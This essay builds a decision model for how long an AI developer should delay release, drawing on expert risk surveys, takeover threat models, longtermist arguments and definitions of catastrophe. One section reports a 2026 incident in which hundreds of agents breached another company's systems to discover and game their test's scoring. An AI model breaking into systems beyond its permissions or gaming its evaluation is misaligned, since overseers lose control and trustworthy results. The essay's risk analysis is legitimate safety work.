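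A small example uses starting risks of 5%, 10%, 25% or 75%, safety progress of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and background risks of 0%, 0.5% or 2%. If the values of each input are equally likely and the three inputs are independent, all 48 combinations are equally likely. Immediate release is the best policy in 18 of them, a delay of one to five years is best in another 18, and a longer delay, of up to 27 years, is best in the remaining 12.

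Choosing the delay that is best in the most combinations would be a mistake. Averaged over all 48 combinations, immediate release is worth 47.5 and a four-year delay is worth 52.9, the highest value of any fixed delay. Four years is the best choice in only two combinations, but it is seldom much worse than the best, while immediate release does very badly when the risk is 75%.

The same calculation gives the value of learning one input before choosing the delay. Learning the starting risk would add 2.7 units of reward, the background risk 0.3 and safety progress 0.2. The developer would release immediately if the starting risk were 5% and wait 11 years if it were 75%. The best delays for the four rates of safety progress range only from two to six years, so learning the rate would change the plan less. A worst-case planner would rank the inputs differently, because a single pessimistic estimate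 of safety progress can determine which delay it chooses.

These results depend on the distributions, especially on including 75%. The analysis shows what follows from a given state of uncertainty, which the analyst has to supply.

### What experts say about the release risk

The most widely quoted figures come from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group, has run since 2016 among authors at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question, one of which set a limit of a hundred years. The median for each version was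 either 5% or 10%, according to the AI Impacts *FAQ*.

The latest round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across the three versions, about half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied. The group thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where it found names.

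Answers to such questions can depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, the typical answer was 2042 for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe also depend on who is asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people attending a talk at Harvard University, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend an event on extinction are likely to be worried already, and researchers who ignore the subject may have had little reason to think about it.

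Another estimate comes from Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with good track records, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The figure combines the judgments of 11 members, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The geometric mean of odds gives less weight to high estimates than an ordinary average does. For example, it combines 5% and 50% into 19%, while their average is 27.5%. Most of the forecasters had at least read one detailed report on the subject. Before joining the group, five of them had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The combined figure for those five was 14%.

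The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a larger panel, in May and June 2026, for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The AI Futures Project's 75% is different because the group offered it only as an example, not as an estimate from a panel.

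### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the spread in the estimates arises because they are for different events. Humanity might be permanently disempowered without mass death, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity need not be permanent. A term such as "irreversible takeover" can also be vague. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover could count as complete when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only after a billion deaths.

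But people also disagree about the same event. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shows how this can happen. He breaks the danger into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at powerful tasks
- there are strong incentives to build them
- systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would
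- some of the deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results
- this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe

Multiplying his probabilities for the six claims gave about 5% by 2070. He later raised this estimate to more than 10%. The product is very sensitive to the individual probabilities. If every claim is given a probability of 60%, the product is 5%, but it rises to 26% if each is given 80% and to 74% if each is given 95%. Fairly ordinary differences of opinion about each claim can therefore produce the whole range of estimates, from those in the surveys to the AI Futures Project's example.

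*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. Discussion during the project did little to bring the two estimates closer. The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions would, in expectation, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point.

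### From a forecast to a release risk

None of these figures is the risk of releasing a particular system today. Forecasts for the whole century account for the chance that nobody builds a dangerous system and for any safety work people do first. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 raises Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI to 38%, although that estimate also covers catastrophes other than takeover.

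The table shows what the developer in the running example would do if it used each estimate as its starting risk anyway.

| Estimate | Probability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 2% | none |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | none |
| AI researchers in 2024, median | 10% | 1 year |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 10% | 1 year |
| AI researchers in 2024, mean | 18.3% | 4 years |
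| Samotsvety, takeover by 2100 | 25% | 5 years |
| Samotsvety, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 7 years |
| AI Futures Project's example | 75% | 10 years |

Using the mean of one survey's risk estimates instead of the median lengthens the delay from one year to four. The median doesn't reflect how far the most worried respondents are from the middle. A developer that treats every respondent as equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the expected value of its decision depends on the average risk. If the developer thinks extreme answers are mostly careless, the median is more sensible.

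Using a low forecast directly has a worse problem. Suppose a forecaster believes every figure in the running example and expects the developer to hold for four years. The release then carries a risk of 8.2%, and the forecaster, allowing for the background risk, will put the chance that this system causes a catastrophe at 8%. A developer who mistakes this 8% for the risk of releasing today will release immediately, at a true risk of 20%. The forecast was low because it assumed the four-year delay.

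A better survey would name the system and its release date, and ask for the risk with and without another year of work. Comparing the two answers would also give an estimate of safety progress. Independent assessors could answer such questions if they had the right information. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies share how they divide their computing power, whether training has pushed a model to appear safer than it is, and the details of any safety incidents.

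### What the 2026 incidents can show

Incidents are appealing evidence because they happened. The best documented is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI invited in. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to game it.

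This shows that agents can reach real systems without permission, and that large numbers of them can act together. We therefore can't assume that a test environment will reliably contain such agents.

Estimating the rate of such events is much harder. The 700 agents took part in the same attack, so they count as closer to one event than to 700. Even if such events happen at random at a steady rate, seeing one in a year gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.6 a year for the long-run average. An outsider also needs to know how many tests ran without trouble, and under what safeguards.

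The catastrophe hazard is the rate of escapes multiplied by the chance that an escape becomes irreversible. With one escape a year, the hazard is 0.1% a year if one escape in a thousand becomes irreversible, and 5% if one in twenty does. The July incident provides evidence about the rate of escapes, but almost none about the chance that one becomes irreversible. Nobody lost control permanently, but it would take 59 equally dangerous escapes without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty is irreversible. Experts evidently expect most accidents to fall well short of catastrophe. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with a 5% chance of the far larger catastrophe by then, even if AI progress is rapid.

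The breach happened during testing, which is part of holding in the running example, so it most directly affects the risk of waiting. Taken alone, a higher risk of waiting favours an earlier release, since a successful release ends that risk in the example. But a developer that discovers its agents will break into another company also learns something about the danger of releasing them. If it raises its estimate of the yearly risk of waiting from 0.5% to 2% and of the starting release risk from 20% to 30%, the two changes cancel and the best delay is still four years. Whether an incident should bring a release forward or push it back depends on which of these changes has the larger effect on the best delay.

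Incident reports would be more useful if companies also published the number of agent runs, the safeguards in place, how far each escape went and what stopped it. Assessors could then estimate how often a failure at one stage leads to failure at the next. The last stage would still have no data, but the estimate for the whole chain would rely on fewer guesses.

### How long a clean record has to be

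A long record without catastrophe is evidence too, and its strength is easy to calculate. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is h every month, and the months are independent. The chance of getting through n months safely is (1 − h)ⁿ. To support the claim that h is below 1%, the record has to be long enough that a monthly risk of 1% would have produced one so clean less than 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

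The developer needs 299 safe months, or about 25 years, and a single catastrophe ends the test. As a rule of thumb, the number of safe periods required at 95% confidence is three divided by the risk limit, so showing that the monthly risk is below 0.1% would take about 250 years.

No irreversible AI catastrophe occurred in the 46 months between the launch of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the end of September 2026. By the same calculation, this short record rules out only monthly risks above 6.3%, a rate at which catastrophe would be more likely than not within a year.

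Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats all months alike. AI systems in 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, and a safe month with a weak system is poor evidence that a strong one is safe. A clean record can be badly misleading in Gan's scenario of an eighteen-month push at full speed, where three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. A laboratory would have a 71% chance of reaching those three months without a catastrophe, and would then face a 65% chance of one before the end.

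The assumption that months are independent can also fail. If a system has a hidden fault that appears only in circumstances that have not yet arisen, a hundred months without a catastrophe count as little more than one observation. Three companies could collect 299 months between them in just over eight years, but if they train their models in similar ways, they are partly testing the same system three times.

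A monthly cap like the one the AI Futures Project proposes therefore can't be based on the accident record. Assessors have to estimate the risk from tests, incidents and an understanding of how the system works.

### The missing measurement of safety progress

Safety progress is the least documented of the three figures because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured it. In his scenario, which he fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

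Gan's monthly figure compounds to about 64% a year, more than three times the 20% in the running example. At that rate of progress, the developer's threshold would fall to 3.0% and its delay to two years. In Gan's terms, safety research in the running example is only about a fifth as productive as he fitted. No published evidence shows which value is closer to the truth, but whether Gan's regulator can keep its two promises also depends on this productivity.

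IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT-led study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several anonymous rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They expected cost-effective precautions to lower all 24 risks, but even with these precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for five of the risks. The study cannot supply a value for s, because catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and because the experts judged a package of precautions rather than a rate of improvement per year.

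To measure progress in practice, researchers could start with failures that are common enough to count. They could apply the safety methods of successive years to one model and run each version through the same confidential tests. If the share of runs in which an agent exceeds its permissions fell from 4% to 3% in a year, progress on that failure would be 25%. Reliably detecting a change of this size takes about 5,300 runs of each version, which is not many for software.

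Showing that catastrophe risk falls at the same rate is harder. Training might remove the clumsy violations that tests catch but leave the rare, well-hidden ones, and measured progress would then overstate the drop in risk. Researchers could check for this by planting known faults in a model and seeing whether the usual methods remove the subtle ones as quickly as the obvious ones. The AI Futures Project also recommends trials in which companies devote a minimum of 5% to 20% of their computing power to safety. If companies started at different times, comparing their failure rates would be fairly close to running an experiment.

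### Extinction and ordinary death as background risk

For background risk, the evidence is better, but the modeller first has to decide what the figure covers. If it covers only human extinction from natural causes, it is tiny. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) includes the argument that nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not wiped out humanity in that time, so it is unlikely to do so in the next hundred. The rule of three turns this into a limit of about 0.03% a year. (The inference is weaker than it looks, since nobody would be around to record a different outcome.)

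New technology adds dangers that have no such record. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 15% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, a catastrophe from any cause will occur by 2100, again one that kills over a tenth of humanity, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. Spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, 15% is about 0.22% a year. The five percentage points not due to AI come to roughly 0.07% a year. Both rates are below the running example's 0.5%, which would add up to 31% by 2100, and either would lengthen the delay from four years to five.

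Which of the two estimates of background risk applies depends on who is deciding. A single developer would include the risk from a rival's dangerous AI, while a government that could hold back every developer at once would exclude it. Better information about how close rivals are to releasing such systems would make the developer's estimate more precise. Records of past wars, pandemics and near misses are evidence about the other background risks.

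Bostrom counts ordinary death instead, at 2.5% a year. That is too high for the next few years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of a little over eight billion people. The rates differ because his model gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, whereas real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age.

The difference matters because the harm from a short delay is the number of people who die during it. His model implies that about 8% of people now alive would die during a 3.2-year wait, compared with about 2.5% at today's death rate. With a death rate of 0.8% in the simplest version of his timing model, and safety progress of 20% a year, the launch threshold falls from 9.8% to about 3%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20% rises from three years to about eight. In the running example, lowering the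 background risk from 2.5% to 0.8% lengthens the delay from one year to four.

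## How the answer depends on the payoffs

Whether ordinary deaths belong in the background risk depends partly on the facts and partly on which losses the decision-maker cares about. Setting the payoffs requires similar judgments about how bad a catastrophe would be, who would bear the loss, and whether anyone could recover from it. Two developers who agree on every probability can still release their AI systems years apart if they differ on these judgments.

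### Combining the payoffs into one number

In the running example with only holding and full release, the payoffs are the yearly reward for holding, the yearly reward after success and the catastrophe cost K. They affect the release threshold through a single ratio. Let U be the value of collecting the holding reward forever in a world with no background risk, which is 1/(1 − β) = 33.3. Then define

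$$w=\frac{U+K}{V+K}$$

This number gives the position of the status quo on a scale from catastrophe, at 0, to success, at 1. The threshold formula becomes

$$p^*=\frac{\beta m+(1-\beta)(1-w)}{1-b(1-s)}$$

With the original figures, U is half of V, so w is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.01985/0.22788, or 8.7%. The table changes one payoff at a time.

| Payoff changed | Value | w | Release threshold | Delay |
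|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe cost K | **0** | **0.50** | **8.7%** | **4 years** |
| | V | 0.75 | 5.4% | 6 years |
| | 100V | 0.995 | 2.2% | 10 years |
| | without limit | 1 | 2.1% | 11 years |
| Yearly reward after success | 1.2 | 0.83 | 4.3% | 7 years |
| | **2** | **0.50** | **8.7%** | **4 years** |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 14.0% | 2 years |
| | without limit | 0 | 15.3% | 2 years |

(Bold marks the original figures.)

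With background risk, the developer eventually releases, however large the loss K from a catastrophe, because once the release risk has fallen to 2.1%, another year of waiting adds as much background risk as it removes in release risk. Without background risk, the release threshold tends to zero as K grows. At K = 100V the threshold is 0.07%, which takes 26 years to reach, and each further tenfold increase in K adds about ten years to the wait.

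A higher reward after success brings release forward, but its effect levels off, as in Bostrom's timing model. The threshold stays between 2.1% and 15.3% for any payoffs that make success better than the status quo and catastrophe worse.

If success brings the same yearly reward as holding, w is 1 whatever K is, and the threshold is again 2.1%. The only benefit of release is then that it ends the background risk. The developer exchanges one chance of catastrophe for another, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out.

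### Patience

The discount factor also determines how much the payoffs matter.

| Discount factor | Threshold if success doubles the reward | Delay | Threshold if success leaves the reward unchanged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.7% | 7 years | 2.3% | 10 years |
| 0.97 | 8.7% | 4 years | 2.1% | 11 years |
| 0.90 | 19.2% | 1 year | 1.6% | 12 years |

As in Bostrom's timing model, an impatient developer releases earlier than a patient one when success doubles the yearly reward, and later when success leaves it unchanged. In the second case, release only protects against background catastrophes, most of which would come many years later. Success needs to raise the yearly reward by only about 2.5% for stronger discounting to bring release forward.

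As the discount factor approaches one, both thresholds approach 2.5%, the threshold for Binder's decision-maker, who cares only about reaching a successful release. Without discounting, the future after success is so long that the rewards of the next few years are negligible, so it makes no difference whether success doubles the reward or multiplies it by ten.

### People alive now, or everyone who could ever live

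The case for such patience rests on how many people could live in the future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10¹³ stars and ten billion people around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would therefore mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

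Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want to maximise total welfare should accept delay if it lowers the risk of extinction, even though the preceding argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of even one billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

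This exchange rate holds only if waiting is safe. In the running example, two years of background risk lower the chance of survival by a percentage point, so a developer with these values still releases after ten years. If the background risk were 0.01% a year, that developer would wait 27 years, while one with the original payoffs would wait only five. The dispute over future generations therefore matters most when background risk is low.

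The sheer number of future people matters less than it seems. If future generations count as a catastrophe cost of 100V, the developer waits ten years. Ten trillion times V, roughly the ratio of 10²³ people to the present population, adds only one more year. Even without any background risk, a cost of that size leads to a wait of about 140 years, because the release risk falls by a fifth every year. (Progress at a constant rate for so long is a strong assumption. If it stalled, the developer might wait indefinitely.)

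Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, on the person-affecting view, extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. He added that advanced technology might arrive in time to give some living people enormously longer and better lives. Someone who holds this view therefore has to balance safety against speed, as Bostrom's 2026 paper does.

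Haggstrom finds the later paper's exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are of great moral importance. Bostrom explains that he had also planned to analyse the best timing for minimising existential risk, but left it out because of length and might never return to it. He stresses that his paper doesn't settle which timeline would be best overall.

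Living people also care about more than their own years of life. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. These wishes belong in the catastrophe cost even if only living people count. If the average person minded the end of the world as much as the loss of their own future, K would equal V, and the developer would wait six years instead of four.

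The best launch date also depends on how much people gain from living past about seventy. If a person who reaches that age has had a full life and gains little from more years, the best date would be significantly later, because success would bring less and the young would have more to lose. Bostrom considers this view but rejects it, arguing that extra years seem unattractive now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could remove.

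The online essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects to giving extinction extraordinary moral weight and traces this weighting to *Astronomical Waste*. It argues that we can reliably foresee only short-term consequences, so we should be very reluctant to impose large harms on living people for gains that would take billions of years to arrive in full.

The essay's argument is a reason to leave distant generations out of K, but a failed release would also kill living people, and soon. Even a developer who fully accepts that argument keeps the original threshold of 8.7% and waits four years.

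### High risk can make safety less valuable

Longtermists often claim both that humanity faces a high risk of extinction and that reducing this risk is overwhelmingly important. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first claim undermines the second, because if humanity will keep facing great dangers, avoiding one catastrophe saves only the short future before the next.

His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives each century of human existence a value v and an extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

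$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, this is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but cannot affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it secures this century and the future after it, together worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. Multiplying this by fr gives a benefit of fv, which does not depend on r, so halving a risk of 20% is worth the same as halving a risk of 2%. Eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century of human existence.

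The higher we think the risk is, the less valuable safety work seems if it lowers that risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk starts at 20%, and 0.5v if it starts at 2%.

Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to safety work. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50v at a risk of 0.2% but only 0.5v at 20%. If value grows with the square of that number, the figures are 49,950v and 4.5v. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth about 0.56v at a risk of 20%.

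Cutting risk does become very valuable again if we assume that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk drops permanently. The table gives the value, in units of v, of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
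| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short because humanity must survive all of it to reach safety. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

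### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. One hope is that humanity will become wiser or more united. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so if they began to act for everyone, they would consider the interests of at most twenty times as many people. He thinks the hypothesis requires a far larger change.

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* one of the best arguments for a time of perils. In that model, people who grow richer gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids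 could direct one towards Earth. A third argument is that humanity will be safer once it has settled other planets, but according to Harris's summary of the paper, this would offer little protection against engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, saying that a proper answer would take too much space. A reader of Harris's summary called this very unsatisfactory, because AI is the main reason most people expect the danger to pass. Another replied that the idea of a godlike AI that fixes everything forever is unproven, and that a single paper doesn't have to refute it.

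*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, argues that AI could end the danger, because superintelligence is a transition risk and, if benign, might permanently neutralise other threats. It puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, which its author calls a subjective judgment.

Uncertainty about the risk can also make a long future more likely than a single estimate suggests. At the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, almost entirely because the lower rate might be right.

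Thorstad has conceded in online discussion that, under many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils gives risk reduction astronomical value. He recommends "shedding zeroes", in which several objections each reduce the estimated value, so no single objection has to defeat it.

### What this means for a release date

The running example assumes a time of perils, because a successful release ends the background risk. To test Thorstad's argument, we can let that risk continue after success at the same yearly rate.

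| Background risk per year | Threshold if it continues after success | Delay | Threshold if success ends it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.6% | 5 years | 8.7% | 4 years |
| 2% | 10.3% | 3 years | 14.4% | 2 years |
| 5% | 14.9% | 2 years | 24.2% | none |

The entries down the second column confirm Thorstad's point that a developer facing a higher continuing risk has less future to protect and so accepts a more dangerous release.

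Comparing the columns shows that the developer should release sooner if the reply to Thorstad is right, even though the reply makes survival more valuable. If a successful release ends the danger, each year of delay prolongs it, which gives the developer an extra reason to hurry. If the danger would pass for some other reason, such as better international institutions, later years of waiting would be safer, so the developer could wait longer. For longtermists who believe in a time of perils, the best time to release therefore depends on what would end it.

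### Catastrophes with survivors

The catastrophe state is absorbing, so every failure in the model is permanent. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and held that the second would be many times worse. After the first, as Thorstad puts it, civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt", while after the second there would be no future generations.

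The first war kills 99% of people now alive, and the second kills everyone. For someone who counts only people now alive, the two wars are almost equally bad, because they differ by roughly 80 million deaths. For someone who also counts future generations, nearly all of the loss in the second war comes from the deaths of the last one percent. These two people should therefore assign very different values to the same disaster in an MDP.

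Suppose that each year after a catastrophe there is a probability c of recovering to the same position as a successful release, and that reward is zero until then. The value of the catastrophe state is

$$C=\frac{\beta c}{1-\beta(1-c)}\,V$$

The table applies this to failed releases and background catastrophes alike.

| Yearly chance of recovery | Value of the catastrophe state | Release threshold | Delay |
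|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.7% | 4 years |
| 0.1% | 2.1 | 8.9% | 4 years |
| 1% | 16.3 | 10.8% | 3 years |
| 10% | 50.9 | 30.0% | none |

A 1% yearly chance of recovery means an average wait of a century, but it still raises the value of the catastrophe state to almost a quarter of the value of success. At 10% a year, failing and then recovering is worth more than holding forever, so the developer releases at once. The effect is larger for a more patient developer, and with a discount factor of 0.999, a 1% yearly chance of recovery would make the catastrophe state worth 91% as much as success.

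These values leave out the suffering and death before recovery. Including them would mean subtracting a separate penalty, which might easily exceed the 16.3 units that recovery adds. The calculation also assumes that the survivors regain everything, but a damaged civilisation might stay poorer or face the same danger again.

Many failures might destroy only part of the world's value from the start. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that other species would probably outlive even a biological attack that killed every human. A developer who maximizes expected value needs to know only the average value of a failed release. If nine failures in ten left the world with half the value of success and the tenth destroyed everything, the average would be 30. With background catastrophes still worth zero, the threshold would rise to 15.8%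 and the delay would fall to two years.

A regulator with a chance constraint needs to separate irreversible failures from recoverable ones. After that two-year delay, the release risk is 12.8%, but the risk of a final catastrophe from the release is only 1.3%. Limiting all failures would therefore lead to a very different release date than limiting only irreversible ones.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

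Some futures might be worse than no future, for example a permanent regime that keeps large numbers of people or other sentient beings in misery. In the running example, such outcomes make the catastrophe cost positive. If one failure in a hundred led to an outcome 100 times as bad as success is good, and the rest led to extinction, K would equal V.

A small chance of an outcome worth −100V can cancel a substantial chance of recovery. With a 1% yearly chance of recovery, the catastrophe state is worth 16.3. If about one catastrophe in 400 led to the −100V outcome instead, the average value of a catastrophe would be back at zero.

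The cost may apply only to a failed release. An asteroid could kill everyone, but it could not create a lasting tyranny. The formulas so far charge K for background catastrophes as well, and this is why the threshold never falls below 2.1%. If background catastrophes are worth zero and only a failed release costs K, the threshold becomes

$$p^*=\frac{V(1-b)-u}{(V+K)\,\big(1-b(1-s)\big)}$$

This tends to zero as K grows. At K = 100V it is 0.09%, and the developer waits 25 years instead of ten. A modeller who assigns the same loss to every catastrophe, whatever its cause, could therefore badly underestimate how long someone worried about extreme suffering would want to wait.

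### Defining catastrophe by performance

Only a permanent loss fits an absorbing state exactly, and some of the expert forecasts use definitions that don't require the loss to be permanent. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk does, because it covers only risks that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the total expected discounted reward from deploying an AI agent, judged by its designer's true preferences, with two reference values, rather than singling out a terrible state.

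The first is the baseline value, V₀, which is the expected reward if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that falls short of the baseline does harm, but the harm may be trivial, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The second reference value sets the scale. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected reward from a sequence of states that has no connection with what the designer wants. To make this precise, Marklund and colleagues use the probability distribution over sequences that has the shortest description as a computer program. For any η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

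$$V_{\text{agent}}\le \eta V_\perp+(1-\eta)V_0$$

An agent that wipes out half the difference between the baseline and the orthogonal value is 0.5-catastrophic. The definition makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, as one would expect where people have spent a long time improving their surroundings.

Their first example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The reward is high near one randomly placed square and low near another. Past human activity has brought the world close to the high-reward square, and people would keep moving it closer without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from later improvement. A path chosen without regard to the two squares has an expected reward of zero, so an agent that achieves 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

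A bad walk through a grid is not a catastrophe, so the paper also discusses Minecraft, a computer game in which players build structures from blocks. Suppose a player has spent years building a city. A program with a core of only 12 symbols can describe a world in which every arrangement of blocks is equally likely. Almost none of these arrangements contains a building, so the orthogonal value corresponds to losing everything the player has made.

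A random arrangement is still far better than the worst case. If the player has a phobia of spiders, the worst world might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings, which a random arrangement is very unlikely to produce. Only a malicious agent would aim for the worst case. Marklund and colleagues argue that the central worry about AI is instead an agent that pursues some unrelated goal and destroys what people value as a by-product.

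A modeller who sets the catastrophe cost K by imagining the worst possible world is assuming that a failed AI would be hostile. If it would instead be indifferent, the orthogonal value is a better guide to K. Even then, K need not be zero, because an indifferent system could still cause great suffering while pursuing its goal.

The definition rates the decision to deploy an agent by its average result, so it doesn't replace the absorbing state. In the running example, the baseline is the value of holding forever, 28.7, and zero is a natural choice for the orthogonal value. Immediate release with a 20% risk of catastrophe is worth 53.3, so it isn't catastrophic to any degree under the definition. Release falls below the baseline only when the risk exceeds 57%, and it becomes 0.5-catastrophic at about 78%. If success were worth 10 a year, release would beat the baseline at any risk up to 91%.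 Someone who wants to limit the chance of a terrible outcome therefore still needs a chance constraint, whose limit implies a range of values for K.

### When tiny probabilities dominate

A very large payoff can determine which choice is best even if it is unlikely. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that a 1% chance of an astronomically large good can still have astronomical expected value. For someone who maximises expected utility, a remote prospect of billions of years of wonderful life could outweigh everything that is likely to happen.

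A payoff that the developer considers extremely unlikely can determine the policy. Suppose the developer in the running example assigns a one-in-a-million probability to success being worth a trillion units. This adds a million to V, which was 66.7, and raises the threshold to 15.3%. If the developer instead assigns that probability to catastrophe causing a loss of a trillion units, K becomes a million and the threshold falls to 2.1%.

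If the developer considers both possibilities equally likely, the threshold returns to 8.7%. The two enormous payoffs are equal in size, so the reward from holding is again halfway between those from catastrophe and success, as it was in the original example. If the good possibility is twice as likely as the bad one, the developer waits three years, and if the bad one is twice as likely, it waits six. The delay therefore depends on the ratio between two tiny probabilities, which nobody knows how to estimate.

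A developer that can wait never accepts a risk above 15.3%, however large the reward. If it must choose between releasing now and never releasing, it would release at any risk below 99.997% when V is about a million. Speculative payoffs are therefore most dangerous when a developer believes this is its last chance to release, as it might in a race.

Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of vast gains decide a choice, and Thorstad raises this worry about arguments from infinite value. One response is to give utility an upper limit, as Jones's more curved utility functions do. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but a modeller can split one possibility into many less likely ones, each below the cut-off. The answer can then depend on how finely the model divides the future.

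If V is infinite, (1 − p)V is infinite for every p below 100%, so expected value cannot distinguish a release with a 1% risk from one with a 99% risk. Even modest growth can make V infinite. With a discount factor of 0.97, this happens if the yearly reward after success grows by about 3.1% a year forever.

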